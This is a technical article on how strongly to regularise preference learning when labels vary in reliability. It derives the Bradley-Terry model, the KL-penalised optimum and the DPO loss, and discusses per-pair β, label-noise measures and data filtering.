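# How strongly to regularise preference learning when labels differ in informativeness

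## Preference labels, the Bradley-Terry model and the KL penalty

Preference learning comes late in a language model's training, when the model can already predict text and, usually, follow instructions. Labellers, who may be people or other models, compare two responses to the same prompt and record which is better. The prompt, the two responses and the recorded choice form a preference pair. Training on these pairs makes responses like the chosen ones more probable and responses like the rejected ones less so. A penalty limits how far the model moves from a frozen copy of the starting model, known as the reference model. The penalty is a coefficient, β, multiplied by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which measures how much their probability distributions differ. Developers usually pick one value of β for every pair. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov,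 Sharma and colleagues, 2023) used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising forum posts.

Some preference labels are much more reliable than others. Zhao (2026), in the deep learning theory monograph *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the example of two answers to a medical prompt. The chosen answer is cautious and cites uncertainty, while the rejected one is shorter and omits a critical caveat. Most raters would probably make the same choice. If both answers contained the caveat and one was merely two sentences longer, raters would split, and the same rater might choose differently a week later. The dataset would still record both pairs in the same form, with one response marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Should the doubtful label influence the model as much as the clear one, under the same β?

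Human studies confirm this difference. Rafailov and colleagues asked volunteers to compare machine-written summaries. Two people judging the same pair agreed 65% of the time when both summaries came from models that performed well, and 87% of the time when one came from a model running at a setting that made its output much worse. If each rater independently picks the more popular response with probability p, two raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Assuming, roughly, that all pairs in a comparison are alike, 65% agreement corresponds to p ≈ 0.77 and 87% to p ≈ 0.93. In *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) also start from the observation that preferences vary in strength. They note that some annotation schemes ask how much better the chosen response is, on a scale that runs down to "negligibly better / unsure". Many datasets, however,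 keep only the choice.

### From reward gaps to choice probabilities

The usual account of where labels come from is a random-utility model, which economists use for choices among products or routes. Each response has a reward r, its true quality by the labeller's standard. The labeller perceives that quality with some error and picks whichever response looks better:

u₁ = r₁ + ε₁,  u₂ = r₂ + ε₂,  and the labeller chooses y₁ if u₁ > u₂.

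Let the two errors be independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve with P(ε ≤ g) = exp(−e^(−g/τ)). The noise scale τ sets how widely the errors spread.

A shortcut that appears in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) gives the choice probability almost at once. Replace each perceived quality u by E = exp(−u/τ), so that the response with the larger u has the smaller E. For a Gumbel error, exp(−ε/τ) follows an exponential distribution with rate 1, which makes E₁ and E₂ exponential with rates e^(r₁/τ) and e^(r₂/τ). Of two independent exponential variables with rates w₁ and w₂, the first is the smaller with probability w₁/(w₁ + w₂). Hence

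p = P(labeller chooses y₁) = e^(r₁/τ) / (e^(r₁/τ) + e^(r₂/τ)) = σ(Δ/τ),

where Δ = r₁ − r₂ is the reward gap and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which most papers write with τ = 1. On this scale the agreement rates above correspond to reward gaps of about 1.2τ for the close comparison and 2.6τ for the lopsided one.

The same formula follows from the difference of the errors. The labeller chooses y₁ whenever ε₂ − ε₁ is less than Δ, and the difference of two independent Gumbel errors with scale τ follows a logistic distribution with mean zero and scale τ, whose cumulative probability at Δ is σ(Δ/τ). Amini and colleagues derive the model this way for language models with τ = 1. (They give the variance of the difference as 1, but the scale is 1 and the variance is π²/3.) *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that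 the model requires only that the difference be logistic. Gaussian errors of equal variance lead instead to the Thurstone–Mosteller model, whose curve has a similar shape and thinner tails. The Gumbel assumption is therefore mostly a convenience, and Zhao defends the model because it yields a simple loss, although real labels also reflect fatigue, expertise and disagreement about values. The independence assumption matters more. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists independence across pairs, with no annotator effects, among the model's premises, and a habit that one labeller brings to many pairs violates it.

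Even a perfect fit to unlimited labels would leave the rewards partly undetermined. Adding any constant c(x) to the rewards of all responses to a prompt x does not change the differences between those rewards, so it does not change any choice probability. The zero point for each prompt is therefore arbitrary, and whether a response is good in absolute terms cannot be determined from any number of comparisons.

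The unit of measurement is arbitrary as well, because multiplying all rewards and τ by the same factor leaves Δ/τ unchanged. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* shows that, in choice models generally, the data identify only the product of the scale parameter (the inverse of τ) and the coefficients of utility. Analysts therefore set the scale to 1, though Bierlaire warns that an unidentified parameter still exists. A reward model that assumes τ = 1 learns r/τ, so noisier labellers produce smaller fitted gaps between the same responses. Once τ is fixed at 1, the scale of the rewards affects the predictions. Doubling all rewards turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 2 and raises the choice probability from 73% to 88%. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference learning by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), therefore goes too far in calling the reward "scale-free" on the grounds that only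 differences count.

A noise scale τ that is the same for every pair can be absorbed into the units of the reward. If τ varies from pair to pair, because some prompts are technical or some labellers hurry, no choice of units removes it.

### Noise that depends on the gap and noise that does not

The noise scale describes errors of judgement, which are likeliest when the two responses are close. Other errors have nothing to do with how close the responses are: a labeller clicks the wrong button, or a script swaps the two columns of a file. The flip rate η is the probability that such an accident reverses the recorded label. The record then shows y₁ as chosen either because the labeller chose it and no flip occurred, or because the labeller chose y₂ and a flip did occur:

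P(record shows y₁ as chosen) = (1 − η)p + η(1 − p) = (1 − 2η)p + η.

The table gives the probability that the recorded label favours the worse response for a baseline labeller, for the same labeller with the noise scale doubled, and for the baseline labeller with a 10% flip rate added.

| Reward gap | τ = 1, η = 0 | τ = 2, η = 0 | τ = 1, η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 27% | 38% | 32% |
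| 2 | 12% | 27% | 20% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 12% | 11% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 1.8% | 10% |

Doubling the noise scale reduces label accuracy more than the flips do at gaps of 1 and 2, but less at a gap of 8. Labels still become reliable under a larger τ once the gap is large enough, but a positive η leaves some of them wrong at any gap. Flips therefore limit the evidence from one label, measured in log-odds, to log((1 − η)/η), which is about 2.2 for a flip rate of 10%.

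Label flips and a larger noise scale are hard to tell apart on close pairs. Near Δ = 0, the choice probability is approximately 1/2 + Δ/(4τ), and flips multiply the second term by 1 − 2η. A 10% flip rate therefore has about the same effect on these pairs as a 25% larger noise scale. Separating the two requires pairs with an obvious answer, where any remaining disagreement between the label and that answer points to flips.

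### The KL penalty and its closed-form solution

Suppose for the moment that the reward function r(x, y) is known. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the trained model gives to response y, and π₀(y | x) for that of the reference model. The standard objective is to choose π so as to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the expectation runs over prompts and over responses that π itself generates, and the KL term averages log(π/π₀) over the same responses. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model near the kind of text on which the learned reward is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

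For a single prompt the problem has an exact solution. Gather the terms of the objective into one logarithm:

E[r − β log(π/π₀)] = −β · E[log(π / (π₀ · exp(r/β)))].

The denominator π₀ · exp(r/β) is not yet a probability distribution, since it need not sum to 1. Let Z(x) be its sum over all responses, and define

π⋆(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The objective now equals −β · KL(π ‖ π⋆) + β log Z(x). The last term does not depend on π, so maximising the objective means minimising the KL divergence, which is zero when π = π⋆ and positive otherwise. The best model is therefore π⋆, the reference model reweighted by exp(reward/β).

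The optimal model is sensitive to β because the reward is divided by β inside the exponential. If one response has a reward 1 unit higher than another, the optimal model multiplies the reference model's odds of the first over the second by e² ≈ 7.4 at β = 0.5, and by e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 at β = 0.1. The solution approaches the reference model as β grows and concentrates on the responses with the highest reward as β falls towards zero.

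The same formula shows that label noise affects the strength of the penalty. We can learn only r/τ from the labels, not r. Maximising E[r/τ] − β · KL gives the same model as maximising E[r] − βτ · KL, so a team that trains on noisier labels (larger τ) without changing β strengthens the penalty relative to true quality.

### The DPO loss, and where it assumes a single β

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reads the solution backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

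r(x, y) = β log(π⋆(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response, which is out of reach. But labels depend only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there the Z(x) terms cancel. For a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l,

r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = βh, with h = log(π(y_w | x)/π₀(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x)/π₀(y_l | x)).

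The quantity h is the log-ratio margin: how much more the trained model favours the chosen response than the reference model does. Zhao points out that h measures a change. A model that already preferred the better response before training starts at h = 0 like any other. The product βh is the implicit reward margin, DPO's own estimate of the reward gap. Putting it into the Bradley-Terry model with τ = 1, and taking the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded label, produces the loss for one pair:

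loss = −log σ(βh).

If a pair had many labels, its average loss would be lowest where σ(βh) matches the share of labels for each response. At β = 0.1, that means h ≈ 12 for the close pair from the summary study, where 77% choose one summary, and h ≈ 26 for the lopsided pair. In general, the average loss is lowest at h = Δ/(βτ) when there are no flips. But when each pair has only one label, there is no share to match, and the loss keeps falling as h grows, however doubtful the label was. The growth of h is then limited only by similar pairs with opposite labels, which pull against each other, and by the finite number of training steps.

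The derivation uses a single β, but every step above would still hold if β differed between prompts, because the KL problem separates by prompt. The derivation does require the same β for all pairs that share a prompt. In their sentiment experiment, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four completions for each of 25,000 film-review openings and formed six pairs from each set of four. If those six pairs had different values of β, the same response would need several different rewards at once, and in general no single KL-regularised objective would have the trained model as its solution. Varying β by pair may still work well in practice, but the derivation does not justify it.

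The other assumption is that τ = 1. If pair i has its own noise scale τᵢ, the correct likelihood is σ(βh/τᵢ), so the coefficient on h varies between pairs even though the KL penalty does not. A per-pair coefficient inside the logistic function can therefore represent either how strongly the objective penalises leaving the reference model on that prompt or how reliable the label is. The formula is the same in both cases, but the two interpretations can imply opposite changes to β when a label is noisy.

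### Two training routes

DPO is an alternative to an older two-stage procedure that is still in use. Developers first train a separate reward model r̂ on the preference pairs with the loss −log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l)), which does not contain β. They then use reinforcement learning, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), to adjust the language model to earn high scores from r̂. The model generates new responses, and the reward for each is its score minus β log(π/π₀). Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, count four models that PPO must hold in memory at once: the trained model, the reference model, the reward model and a value model that predicts future reward. DPO needs only the trained and reference models, and it works from a fixed set of pairs.

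DPO and the two-stage procedure share an objective but apply β at different points. In DPO, β multiplies h in the same expression that contains the label, so changing β for one doubtful pair takes a line of code. The two-stage procedure uses the labels to fit a reward model and applies β only afterwards, when it trains the policy on newly generated responses. These responses have no labels, so a doubtful label can affect the penalty only if the reward model also outputs a measure of its uncertainty.

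The penalty also acts differently during training in DPO and in reinforcement learning. In *Lecture 6* of his course on learning from human feedback, Lambert describes the final KL distance in DPO as static, because the dataset and the chosen β determine it in advance. Reinforcement learning applies the penalty to every fresh sample, and some runs adjust its strength during training. Raheja and Pochhi write that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimum, so the model can drift from the reference model before it gets there.

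For the same reason, equal values of β can give penalties of different strength. DPO fixes the unit of reward by setting τ = 1, but a team that runs reinforcement learning can rescale the reward model's output. Doubling every score has the same effect on the solution as halving β, so a reader needs to know the spread of the rewards to judge how strong a reinforcement-learning penalty is at a reported β of 0.1.

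## Measuring how informative a label is

Setting β according to how informative a label is requires a measure of informativeness, but researchers define the term differently. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SP2DPO*, call a pair informative when the responses differ in something important, such as safety, and the judgement is confident. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) uses the word for pairs whose responses a trained model can barely tell apart. Two teams applying these definitions to the same dataset could keep opposite halves of it.

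A label's "informativeness" can mean at least four things: the Fisher information it carries about the reward gap, the probability that it orders the two responses correctly, the size and importance of the difference between the responses, or how much the current model still has to learn from the pair.

### Fisher information about the reward gap

Fisher information measures how precisely data determine an unknown number. Let q be the probability that the record shows y₁ as chosen. The Fisher information of one label about the reward gap Δ is

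I(Δ) = (dq/dΔ)² / (q(1 − q)).

The numerator is large when a small change in the gap changes the choice probability a lot. The denominator is the variance of a single label, coded as 1 or 0. For a clean label with τ = 1, q is simply p = σ(Δ), and the slope of the logistic function is p(1 − p). Hence

I(Δ) = (p(1 − p))² / (p(1 − p)) = p(1 − p),

which is 0.25 at a tie and 0.09 at p = 0.9. With n independent labels on the same pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly 1/√(nI). Reaching a standard error of 0.5 therefore takes about 16 labels at a tie and 44 at p = 0.9.

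With a flip rate of η, q = (1 − 2η)p + η and the slope shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2η:

I(Δ) = (1 − 2η)² (p(1 − p))² / (q(1 − q)).

For η = 0.2, the information at a tie is 0.36 × 0.0625 / 0.25 = 0.09. At p = 0.9, q is 0.74 and the information is 0.36 × 0.0081 / 0.1924 ≈ 0.015. The same precision now takes 44 labels at a tie and about 264 on the lopsided pair. Flips reduce the information more for the lopsided pair because, besides flattening the curve, they add variance to labels that were nearly predictable.

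A label on a tie is a coin toss, but it carries the most Fisher information because Fisher information concerns the size of the gap. If the gap grows from 0 to 0.5, the share of labels for y₁ rises from 50% to 62%, and a hundred labels would usually reveal the change. If it grows from 4 to 4.5, the share rises from 98.2% to 98.9%, which a hundred labels would rarely reveal. Labels near a tie are therefore the best ones to collect in quantity for measuring a gap, though a single one is close to useless for deciding which response is better. Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so a model can use this information only by pooling similar pairs.

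### Reliability, importance and what remains to be learned

If y₁ is the better response, a label gives the true order with probability q. At p = 0.9, q is 90% for a clean label and 74% with a 20% chance of a flip. q rises with the gap, whereas Fisher information falls.

A label can be reliable even when the difference between two answers is trivial, because reliability depends on Δ/τ and not on Δ alone. If two answers differ only in that one misspells a name, nearly everyone will choose the correct spelling, although the error matters little. If two answers recommend different doses of a drug and one dose is dangerous, the difference matters a great deal, but labellers without medical training may split evenly. He et al. therefore ask annotators to rate separately the type of difference (on a list running from safety down to style), its magnitude, and their confidence.

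Ideally, we would measure how much the model has yet to learn from a pair by the difference between the true choice probability and the model's current prediction, σ(βh). This measure changes during training, while the other three stay fixed. The true probability is unknown, so DPO uses the recorded label instead. Apart from a factor of β, it weights each pair's gradient by σ(−βh), the probability that the model gives to the opposite label. The weight is 0.5 for every pair at the start of training. It is 0.12 when the implicit reward margin is 2 and 0.88 when the margin is −2. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *ROPO* that a label that contradicts the model gets the largest weight, which is risky if the label is wrong.

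### Ways of estimating informativeness

Repeated labels give the most direct evidence, since the share of labellers who pick a response estimates q. However, collecting three labels per pair triples the labelling cost, and even ten leave a standard error of up to 16 percentage points. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes a compromise in which most comparisons went to one labeller, but each labeller also drew 10–20% of their questions from a shared pool. Where enough labels overlapped, taking the majority of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Majority voting would be expected to give 78% if all pairs were alike and everyone erred independently, but only 73% if half the pairs were coin tosses and the rest nearly certain. The result suggests, though on a subset of the data, that many pairs were uncertain and that extra labels helped somewhat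 on most of them.

Agreement between labellers can overstate or understate how informative their labels are. Labellers who all like long answers will agree without being right, and a section below covers such shared errors. Disagreement can also come from something other than error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that much of it reflects real differences in what people value. If 60% of people want a brief answer and 40% a detailed one, the labels look like those of a noisy labeller comparing two answers of similar quality, even if every individual is certain.

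Asking the same person twice helps to separate a person's own inconsistency from differences between people. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for cases where someone had rated nearly the same item more than once, using two datasets with 100-point scales. In PRISM, a person's two scores differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of 683 cases. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms the figure was 35.7% of 673 cases, but four of the seven prompt pairs differed in meaning, so some of the changes in score were warranted. On the three equivalent pairs, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points. These are ratings of single items, and people may be more consistent when they compare two responses side by side.

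Asking labellers how strongly they prefer a response adds little to the cost of a label. The summarisation team used a nine-point confidence scale. People use such scales differently, so the team set a separate threshold for each labeller, above which it expected labels to match its own judgement 80% of the time. To set these thresholds, the researchers had to label comparisons themselves. The wording of the question also matters, because "how much better?" is about the size of the difference, while "how sure are you?" is about the label's reliability.

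To build a reward-model ensemble, developers train several reward models, say five, on different samples of the labels and compare the gaps they predict for a pair. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, list ensembles among the ways to estimate confidence in a label. The average predicted gap, passed through σ, estimates the label's reliability, while the spread between the models estimates how poorly the data determine the gap. With plenty of data on true ties, all five models will predict a gap near zero, so the spread will be small even though the labels are random. Models trained on the same biased labels can also agree closely on a wrong gap.

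A language model can rate each pair directly. He and colleagues gave 59,960 pairs to three commercial models, each with three differently worded prompts, for about 540,000 judgements. They then multiplied the rated magnitude of the difference by the confidence in that rating, and used the resulting score to set β for each pair. Multiplying loses the distinction between magnitude and confidence, since a large difference judged with low confidence (0.9 × 0.3) scores the same as a small difference judged with high confidence (0.3 × 0.9). The order of the answers can also affect a model's verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that when the order of two similar answers was swapped, GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%. Those models are old and the answers were deliberately similar, but it is worth querying any judge a second time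 with the order swapped.

The implicit reward margin takes almost no extra compute, because DPO already calculates it, but it depends on the label being assessed. If the model favours y₁ by a margin of 1.5, βh is +1.5 when y₁ is labelled as chosen and −1.5 when the label is flipped. The absolute value |βh| stays the same and can be used to estimate the gap, while the sign shows only whether the model and the label agree. A low or negative margin may therefore mean that the label is wrong or that the model misjudges the pair, and a margin near zero may just mean that the pair is close.

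Once the model has trained on a pair, its margin partly reflects the memorised label, so a fair estimate needs a model trained on other data. The margin is also uninformative too early in training. Liang and colleagues calculate how close to the optimum a model's predicted probabilities must be to guarantee a lower loss on a correct label than on a flipped one. If 30% of labels are flipped and 60% of people would agree on a pair, the probabilities must be within 4 percentage points of the optimum.

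### How noisy preference datasets are

Papers on this subject often state that 20–40% of preference labels are noisy. Liang and colleagues repeat the range with seven citations, and Gao, Alon and Metzler support it with a table of rates from earlier work. Only one row of that table concerns human labellers. It cites *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* and gives 19–37% for MT-Bench, a benchmark of 80 multi-turn questions. In that study, two human judges agreed on 81% of votes excluding ties and 63% including them. The corresponding disagreement rates are exactly 19% and 37%, so the "noise rate" appears to be the rate at which two people disagree. The judges were 58 people, mostly graduate students, whom the study treats as experts, not the crowd workers that Gao, Alon and Metzler mention. The table's other rows, from 15% to about 41%, cover language-model judges and reward models, and when a model and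 a human label differ, either may be wrong.

A disagreement rate overstates the share of bad labels. If all pairs are alike, the earlier agreement formula, p² + (1 − p)², implies that at 19% disagreement, about 11% of labels favour the less popular response. That share reaches 19% only if labellers are either unanimous or evenly split on every pair, and where they are evenly split, neither label is wrong. The table applies this calculation to three studies. The two InstructGPT rows come from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which compared the people who labelled its training data with a separate group who did not.

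| Labellers | Two labellers agree | Labels for the less popular response |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 72% | 17–28% |
| InstructGPT, training group | 73% | 16–27% |
| InstructGPT, separate group | 77% | 13–23% |
| MT-Bench, ties excluded | 81% | 11–19% |

Some of this disagreement comes from people missing things. In the summarisation study, researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Discussion also encourages people to conform, so the 95% figure probably overstates how much they really agreed.

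Recent agreement figures vary more widely, partly because they measure different things. *SocialArena* (2026) had three annotators choose among four labels. All three agreed on 39% of items, exactly two agreed on 53%, and all three differed on 8%. A randomly chosen pair of annotators therefore agreed about 57% of the time, against 25% by chance. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports 83% raw agreement between humans on MT-Bench, but a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.48, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It also reports 67% raw agreement between GPT-4 and humans, whereas *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* found 85% without ties and 66% with them. The treatment of ties could account for most of that difference, so concluding that a judge model is worse than a person requires checking how ties were treated.

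*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels which a classifier's predictions contradict. It flagged 1.4% of labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer and 6.1% in UltraFeedback, but 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. The two high figures are probably not flip rates, because the classifier seems to have assessed each response without the one it was paired with. The paper studies reward models that score one response at a time, and its count of 321,600 samples for HH-RLHF is twice the roughly 161,000 pairs in that dataset's training set. A rejected response may be good and have lost to a better one, so a classifier that assesses responses separately will contradict many correct labels.

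In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), a paper on simulated robots, human labels contradicted the task's known reward in 60% of pairs in one dataset and 55% in another. The paper calls these contradictions noise, but random error alone cannot push the error rate above 50%. Unless the excess is a quirk of the sample, it indicates that people were judging by some standard other than the reward.

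Gao, Alon and Metzler simulated the effect of label noise by training a 770-million-parameter model with DPO. The labels came from a larger reward model, and the researchers corrupted them by known amounts. Below 30% noise, each 10-percentage-point increase in noise lowered the trained model's win rate against the starting model by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20–30 points. At 45% noise, the trained model still won more than half the time.

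### Training on hard pairs

The simplest way to handle unreliable labels is to drop the pairs that carry them. Gao, Alon and Metzler kept only the pairs whose responses their reward model scored far enough apart. When the noise depended on the reward gap, a confidence threshold of 0.8 consistently improved results, although it removed more than half the data. A threshold of 0.99 removed too much. When labels were flipped uniformly at random, filtering did not help, because wide-gap pairs contained as many flipped labels as close ones. The filter also used the same reward model that defined the correct answers, which no real team could do.

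Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measure a pair's difficulty by how late in training a model learns to rank it correctly when it is held out. The learning order of 300 test pairs was much the same across 40 runs with different models and training samples. Tracking every pair through training is slow, so they use validation loss instead. They train on half the data, compute the DPO loss on the other half, and average over three random splits. The two measures have a rank correlation above 0.92.

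They then trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on two datasets, with β fixed at 0.01. Training on only the easiest 50% of pairs in one dataset, or the easiest 60% in the other, gave better results than training on all the pairs. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as presenting them from easy to hard, so the gain came from leaving out the hard pairs.

To test whether the hard pairs were simply mislabelled, Gao, Li and colleagues reversed the labels of the hardest 40%, and performance still dropped. They conclude that hard pairs mostly exceed the model's capacity, and support this by finding that the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for one with 14 billion. But the reversal test does not rule out label errors or ties, because reversing labels helps only if most of them were wrong. If 30% were wrong, reversal makes 70%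 wrong, and if the hardest pairs were ties, the new labels are as random as the old. The test also used the cleaner of the two datasets. Hard pairs did more harm on the other, UltraFeedback, in which earlier work had found mislabelled examples. Limited capacity, ties and a sizeable minority of errors may all contribute to the harm from hard pairs.

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection* recommends the reverse, ranking pairs by implicit reward margin and keeping those with the smallest. Validation loss is −log σ(βh), so these are the high-loss pairs that the other method discards. Either method can be right, depending on the data. Small-margin pairs include close comparisons, which carry a lot of Fisher information, but also wrong labels and distinctions that the model cannot learn. A team choosing between the methods should first read a sample of its own small-margin pairs to see which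 kind is most common.

Filtering does not always improve reward models either. The summarisation team found that low-confidence labels improved its reward model less than high-confidence ones did, but that including them was still better than excluding them. Dropping labellers with poor agreement rates did not help.

### Four example pairs

Zhao's two medical comparisons show how the measures can disagree. Suppose p is 0.6 when the answers differ only by two sentences in length, and 0.9 when one of them omits a critical caveat. With τ = 1, the reward gaps are 0.4 and 2.2. Each pair appears once with clean labels and once with a 20% flip rate. The last column gives the distance between the true choice probability and the prediction of a model that still predicts 50% for both pairs. For a model that had already learned these probabilities, every entry in that column would be zero. The pair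 with the missing caveat and flipped labels ranks last by Fisher information but second by reliability, and flips don't change either of the last two columns.

| Pair | Fisher information | Label gives true order | Size and importance | Left to learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close, no flips | 0.240 | 60% | 0.4, minor | 10 points |
| Close, 20% flips | 0.084 | 56% | 0.4, minor | 10 points |
| Far apart, no flips | 0.090 | 90% | 2.2, safety | 40 points |
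| Far apart, 20% flips | 0.015 | 74% | 2.2, safety | 40 points |

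## Which way β should move when labels are noisy

Two papers that vary β disagree about what a higher value does. *β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) states that low values lead to aggressive updates and high values to conservative ones. *SP²DPO* (He and colleagues) states that larger values enforce "stronger updates", while smaller ones keep the model closer to the reference model. A developer who wants a doubtful label to count for less would raise β if following *β-DPO* and lower it if following *SP²DPO*.

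Each claim holds at a different stage of training. Wu and colleagues treat β as the coefficient of the KL penalty, which determines where a fully trained model ends up. He and colleagues look at the gradient, which determines how strongly each pair moves the model along the way. (Their appendix also derives β as the penalty's coefficient, so *SP²DPO* contains both views.)

### How hard a pair pulls, and for how long

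The loss for one pair is −log σ(βh). The derivative of log σ(z) is σ(−z), and the chain rule adds a factor of β, so the gradient with respect to the log-ratio margin h has size

pull = β · σ(−βh).

The factor β strengthens every pull. The factor σ(−βh), the model's probability for the opposite label, shrinks as h grows, and it shrinks faster when β is large. The table compares two values of β.

| Log-ratio margin h | Pull at β = 0.1 | Pull at β = 0.3 |
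|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.073 | 0.286 |
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.150 |
| 6.9 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.014 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.0007 |

At the start of training, where h = 0, the larger β pulls three times as hard. The two pulls are equal when u³ − 3u − 2 = 0, where u = e^(h/10). The only positive root is u = 2, which gives h = 10 log 2 ≈ 6.9. Beyond that point the larger β pulls less, so it stops sooner.

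A larger β also makes a wrong label more harmful when it contradicts the model. At h = −10, the label pulls almost four times as hard.

Differentiating the pull with respect to β gives σ(−βh) · (1 − βh · σ(βh)). This is positive when the implicit reward margin βh is below about 1.28, which means the model gives the recorded label a probability below about 78%. Raising β slightly strengthens the pull of these pairs and weakens the pull of the rest. *ξ-DPO* (2026) reports the same pattern for a related loss that compares log-probabilities per token and has no reference model.

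Kruzhilov (2026) measured both effects in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset. The training used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each parameter by the learning rate times the gradient. At the first step, the gradient divided by β was constant to within about 2% over a twentyfold range of β, as the formula predicts for h = 0. The distance travelled by the end of training, measured as KL divergence per token, rose and then fell as β increased. It was 0.04 at β = 0.0005, reached about 1.0 between β = 0.0025 and β = 0.003, and fell to 0.54 at β = 0.01 and to 0.01 at β = 0.3.

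To explain the peak, Kruzhilov assumes that training on a pair effectively ends once its pull drops below some threshold δ, which depends on the learning rate, the gradient noise and the number of steps. Setting β · σ(−βh) = δ gives the margin at which training stops:

h_stop = (1/β) · log(β/δ − 1), for β > 2δ.

If β is below 2δ, the pull is too weak from the start and the model hardly moves. The stopping margin is largest at β ≈ 4.6δ and shrinks as β increases further. Kruzhilov estimated δ ≈ 0.0006 from the same runs, so the peak's position is not an independent prediction, but the curve's shape matched the measurements. Most teams use values of β well above the peak for these runs. In that range, a larger β does leave the model closer to the reference model, as Wu and colleagues claim.

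Most language models are trained with AdamW rather than plain SGD. AdamW divides each parameter's update by a running average of its recent gradient sizes, which cancels any factor shared by all pairs. Kruzhilov estimates that this compensation works well for β between 0.01 and 0.2. Raising a single β under AdamW therefore has little effect on the size of early updates and mainly makes learning stop earlier. Differences in β between pairs still matter because the divisor is the same for every pair in a batch, so a pair with three times the β of the others starts with three times their weight in the update.

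The loss curve is a poor guide to choosing β, because the loss depends on β and h only through their product. Kruzhilov trained two models on UltraFeedback, one with β = 0.01 and the other with β = 0.02 and half the learning rate. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but their KL divergences differed by a factor of about three, and their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following benchmark, differed by about 14 percentage points.

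### The calibration argument for a lower β

The gradient shows how a pair moves the model, but choosing β also requires a view of where h should end up. Write λ for the KL penalty that the developer wants to apply to true reward, to keep it apart from the β inside the DPO loss. The closed-form solution multiplies the reference model's odds by exp(Δ/λ), so the ideal model has

h = Δ/λ.

With unlimited labels on each pair and no flips, DPO instead reaches the margin derived earlier,

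h = Δ/(βτ).

The two agree when β = λ/τ. Kruzhilov derives the same relation. If λ is 0.1, a pair with τ = 1 needs β = 0.1 and a pair with τ = 2 needs β = 0.05. If both pairs used β = 0.1, the noisier pair would end up with half the intended margin.

A developer cannot determine τ from labels alone, but needs only the relative noise to vary β by pair. If one group of labellers is twice as noisy as another, its pairs should have half the β, and a sweep can find the overall level of β. Varying β this way also keeps a single reward for each response, because λ is the same for all pairs.

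The argument applies to the noise scale, and not to every label that resembles a coin flip. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer one response. The reward gap could be 0.4 with τ = 1, or 4 with τ = 10. At λ = 0.1 the ideal margin is 4 in one case and 40 in the other, though the labels look the same. The close pair needs no change in β, since a fixed β of 0.1 already gives it a small margin. Agreement rates are therefore not enough to set β. Writing p for the share who prefer the better response, τ equals Δ/log(p/(1 − p)), and so

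β = λ · log(p/(1 − p)) / Δ.

For a given reliability, a larger gap implies a larger noise scale and so a smaller β. The rule that He and colleagues use raises β with both the magnitude of the difference and confidence. This rule does not follow from calibration and needs some other justification.

Real training runs also fall short of the calibrated margin, which is inversely proportional to β. In Kruzhilov's sweep, lowering β by a factor of 30, from 0.3 to 0.01, raised the average margin on held-out pairs by a factor of only about six, from 12 to 75. When pairs share the parameters of one network, h also doesn't have to fall as β rises. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) allow for both cases in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* by estimating for each pair whether a slightly higher β would widen or narrow the separation between its responses.

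### The ceiling that flips impose

Flips also push h below its ideal value, but changing β corrects for them less well. Flips cap the log-odds that DPO tries to match at log((1 − η)/η), which is about 1.39 for η = 0.2. Since βh matches these log-odds, h can't exceed 13.9 at β = 0.1 or 4.6 at β = 0.3, however large the reward gap. Raising β in response to flips would lower this limit, which is already too low for pairs with large gaps.

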